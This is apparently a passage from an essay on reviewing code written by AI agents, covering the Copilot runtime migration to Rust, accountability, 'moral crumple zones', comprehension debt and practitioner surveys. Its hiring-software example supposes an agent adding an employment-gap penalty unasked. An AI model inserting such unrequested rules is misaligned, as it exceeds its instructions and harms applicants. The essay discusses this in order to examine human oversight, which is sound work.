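GitHub took a more gradual approach to rewriting the software that runs its Copilot agent. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the company moved more than 800,000 lines from TypeScript to Rust in about 14.5 weeks. It made the old and new parts work together and kept releasing new versions throughout. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, a post on the company's blog, Toub (2026) says a rewrite this size wasn't practical before agents.

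Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines credited the migration to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use, but that engineer had a team's support. The work went through 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review. If those requests contained all the new code, they averaged about 6,250 lines each. At that size, reviewers probably did not read every line closely, though they could still have checked the design, the tests and the riskiest parts.

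Both projects had an unusually exact specification because the new program was supposed to do what the old one did. If the two gave different results for the same input, someone could investigate without having read the rest of the code. A new product has no earlier version to compare with, so Eisele (2026) argues in *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap* that development with agents needs a specification detailed enough to make correctness checkable.

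### When people disagree about the specification

Suppose the employer asks an agent to translate the shortlisting function into Rust. The penalty for employment gaps counts as correct under the old tests. The new version passes them, so the translation is accurate and keeps the penalty. A better AI reviewer would only make it more certain that the translation kept the penalty.

The employer could add a fairness test, such as requiring the function to shortlist women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. Agents could then run this test after every change, and would do so more reliably than a person reading the code. But someone first has to choose the measure, the groups and the 80% threshold, and when fairness measures conflict, the employer can't determine from further testing whose complaint matters more.

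Monperrus replies that code review is the wrong place for such ethical questions. He would address them when a team sets requirements and by monitoring the software after release. This works well for choices that people make before coding begins, and it could involve recruiters and applicants' representatives who would never read a pull request. But the agent added the gap penalty unasked while writing the code, so a review of the requirements couldn't have found it, and monitoring could find it only after the function had rejected real applicants.

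His system would send a change to a person if an agent flagged it as uncertain or high-risk. But an agent that has seen many similar hiring rules may treat the penalty as normal and not flag it. A developer might miss it for the same reason, so someone who understands hiring still has to approve the rules, including any the agent added. Agents can then check whether the code follows them.

A recruiter or manager has no special authority on fairness, and the experiments on biased recommendations showed that people readily add their own preferences. An AI might apply a chosen standard more consistently. The argument for having a human choose the standard is that applicants, employees and courts can demand reasons from that person, and the employer can replace them.

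### Who answers for harm, and who hears an appeal?

Scott Logic argues that a team can delegate writing code to a language model but not accountability for the code. However, people can be accountable for code without reading every line. A factory manager is responsible for defective products without inspecting each one, and a software company can likewise be liable for code that only agents reviewed. The engineer who deploys the agents can be accountable for the limits and tests they work under.

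Putting a person's name on each approval can make accountability worse. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The operator shields the system and its makers from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so a crew used to automated flying suddenly had to fly by hand. Elish argues that accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' mistakes and gave too little attention to the system that had put them in that position.

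If Monperrus is right that people can't meaningfully review AI-written code, compulsory human approval turns reviewers into moral crumple zones, who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. An engineer who has to approve 60 changes in an eight-hour day has at most eight minutes on average for each. It would be unfair to hold that engineer solely responsible for a missed fault, and whoever set the workload should share the blame.

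Monperrus's own arrangement carries a similar risk. Like the crew of flight 447, people would take over when the problem was hardest. They would see only the changes that were difficult for agents, and would have to judge them with less practice and less knowledge of the surrounding code.

People harmed by a decision also need a human to appeal to, but that person doesn't necessarily have to review code. A separate appeals officer may even be fairer, because a reviewer who approved the code has a reason to defend it. An AI system could help by rechecking a rejected application within minutes, whereas a small recruitment department might take weeks.

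But the officer needs to understand the rule and be able to change it. Suppose an applicant explains that their employment gap was parental leave. An officer who knows only the score can reverse that one rejection, but one who knows about the three-point penalty can also look for everyone else it affected and have the penalty removed. Appeals are therefore mainly a reason to have people who understand what the software does, whether or not they read its code.

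### Who still understands the software?

As *Agentic Code Review* explains, code review used to give teams some of that understanding as a side effect, because they learned how a system fitted together by reading each other's changes. Monperrus accepts that replacing human review could reduce the informal conversations through which this knowledge spreads. Agents can supply explanations on request, but these won't help a team when the system fails if nobody has read them.

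Monperrus suggests pair programming and structured mentoring as substitutes for learning through code review. Thoughtworks describes one version, in which a senior engineer, a junior engineer and an AI agent work together. The junior directs the work and the senior shows how to question the agent's output, so both learn about the code while they can still change it. This may well teach more than written comments on a finished pull request. But it takes two people's time at once, which would use up part of the saving he expects from ending human review.

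How much knowledge a team loses also depends on which changes it stops reviewing. Adams and colleagues think Meta's trade-off is favourable for now, because the changes that RADAR handles differ from those people usually review. Few engineers would learn much from approving the removal of unused code. Adams and colleagues warn that the trade-off could become less favourable as automation expands to more kinds of work.

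Reviewing only plans and architecture may not be enough either. Practitioners in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describe "comprehension debt", a growing gap between what a program does and what its developers understand. Some fear that this gap will grow even when reviewers are careful, if they concentrate on high-level intent and never learn how the details work. The next review then becomes harder because reviewers know less about the code they are judging.

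### How practitioners divide

Agarwal and colleagues gathered 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, and used language models to select and label a sample of 3,100 about code review. They then built a theory from the labels by hand, with 67 links between factors such as workload, reviewer skill and code quality. They don't count how many people take each side, and a count wouldn't have been representative, because the sample over-represents enthusiastic early adopters and companies selling AI tools, and some of the posts may be AI-written.

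Practitioners broadly agree that replacing human reviewers makes review faster, but they disagree about whether it improves or harms quality and security. One source in the study says an AI review tool catches about 82% of planted bugs, while another says such tools find style problems but miss faults that appear only under heavy use. These claims could both be true of different tools and projects. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the skill of a team's reviewers and how the team organises the work, not only on the technology.

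Martin is among the clearest supporters of replacing human reviewers. His starting rule is "I will not read a line of this code", and he relies on automated checks, several AI reviewers and tests that agents write. He admits that it isn't safe to stop reading code, and accepts more faults at release in exchange for speed. But he writes the requirements himself and tries out the finished product as a user would. He says different models can still agree on the wrong thing if the specification is wrong, so he won't let agents decide what to build.

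Others want to redesign review without ending it. *Code Review (As We Know It) Must Die* argues that a list of changed lines doesn't show what the author intended, and that teams put every change through the same process regardless of risk. Some readers took an earlier essay by Majors as advice to abandon code review now, but Majors (2026) denies having said this in *AI demands more engineering discipline. Not less*.

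Scott Logic defends the human bottleneck as a necessary safeguard for a project's long-term health. The Linux developer Jonathan Corbet mocks the idea that better specifications will make review unnecessary: "We just have to get the specifications right in our vibe-coded future." "Vibe coding" means having AI write software without looking closely at the code. His objection has some merit, since people often discover what they want only when they see a program do something else. Specifications were far easier to get right for Bun and Copilot because a working program already existed.

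Developers' behavior may be more informative than what they write. Agarwal and colleagues also examined public GitHub projects and found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, about the same as for human-written ones. In these projects, human review of agents' work became more common as agents improved, while Meta was moving routine changes away from human review.

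But the review was often not independent. For 40.1% of the agent-written requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. The comparable figure for human-written requests was 21.5%. That developer didn't write the code, but may have given the agent an instruction that caused a fault in it. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if this developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.
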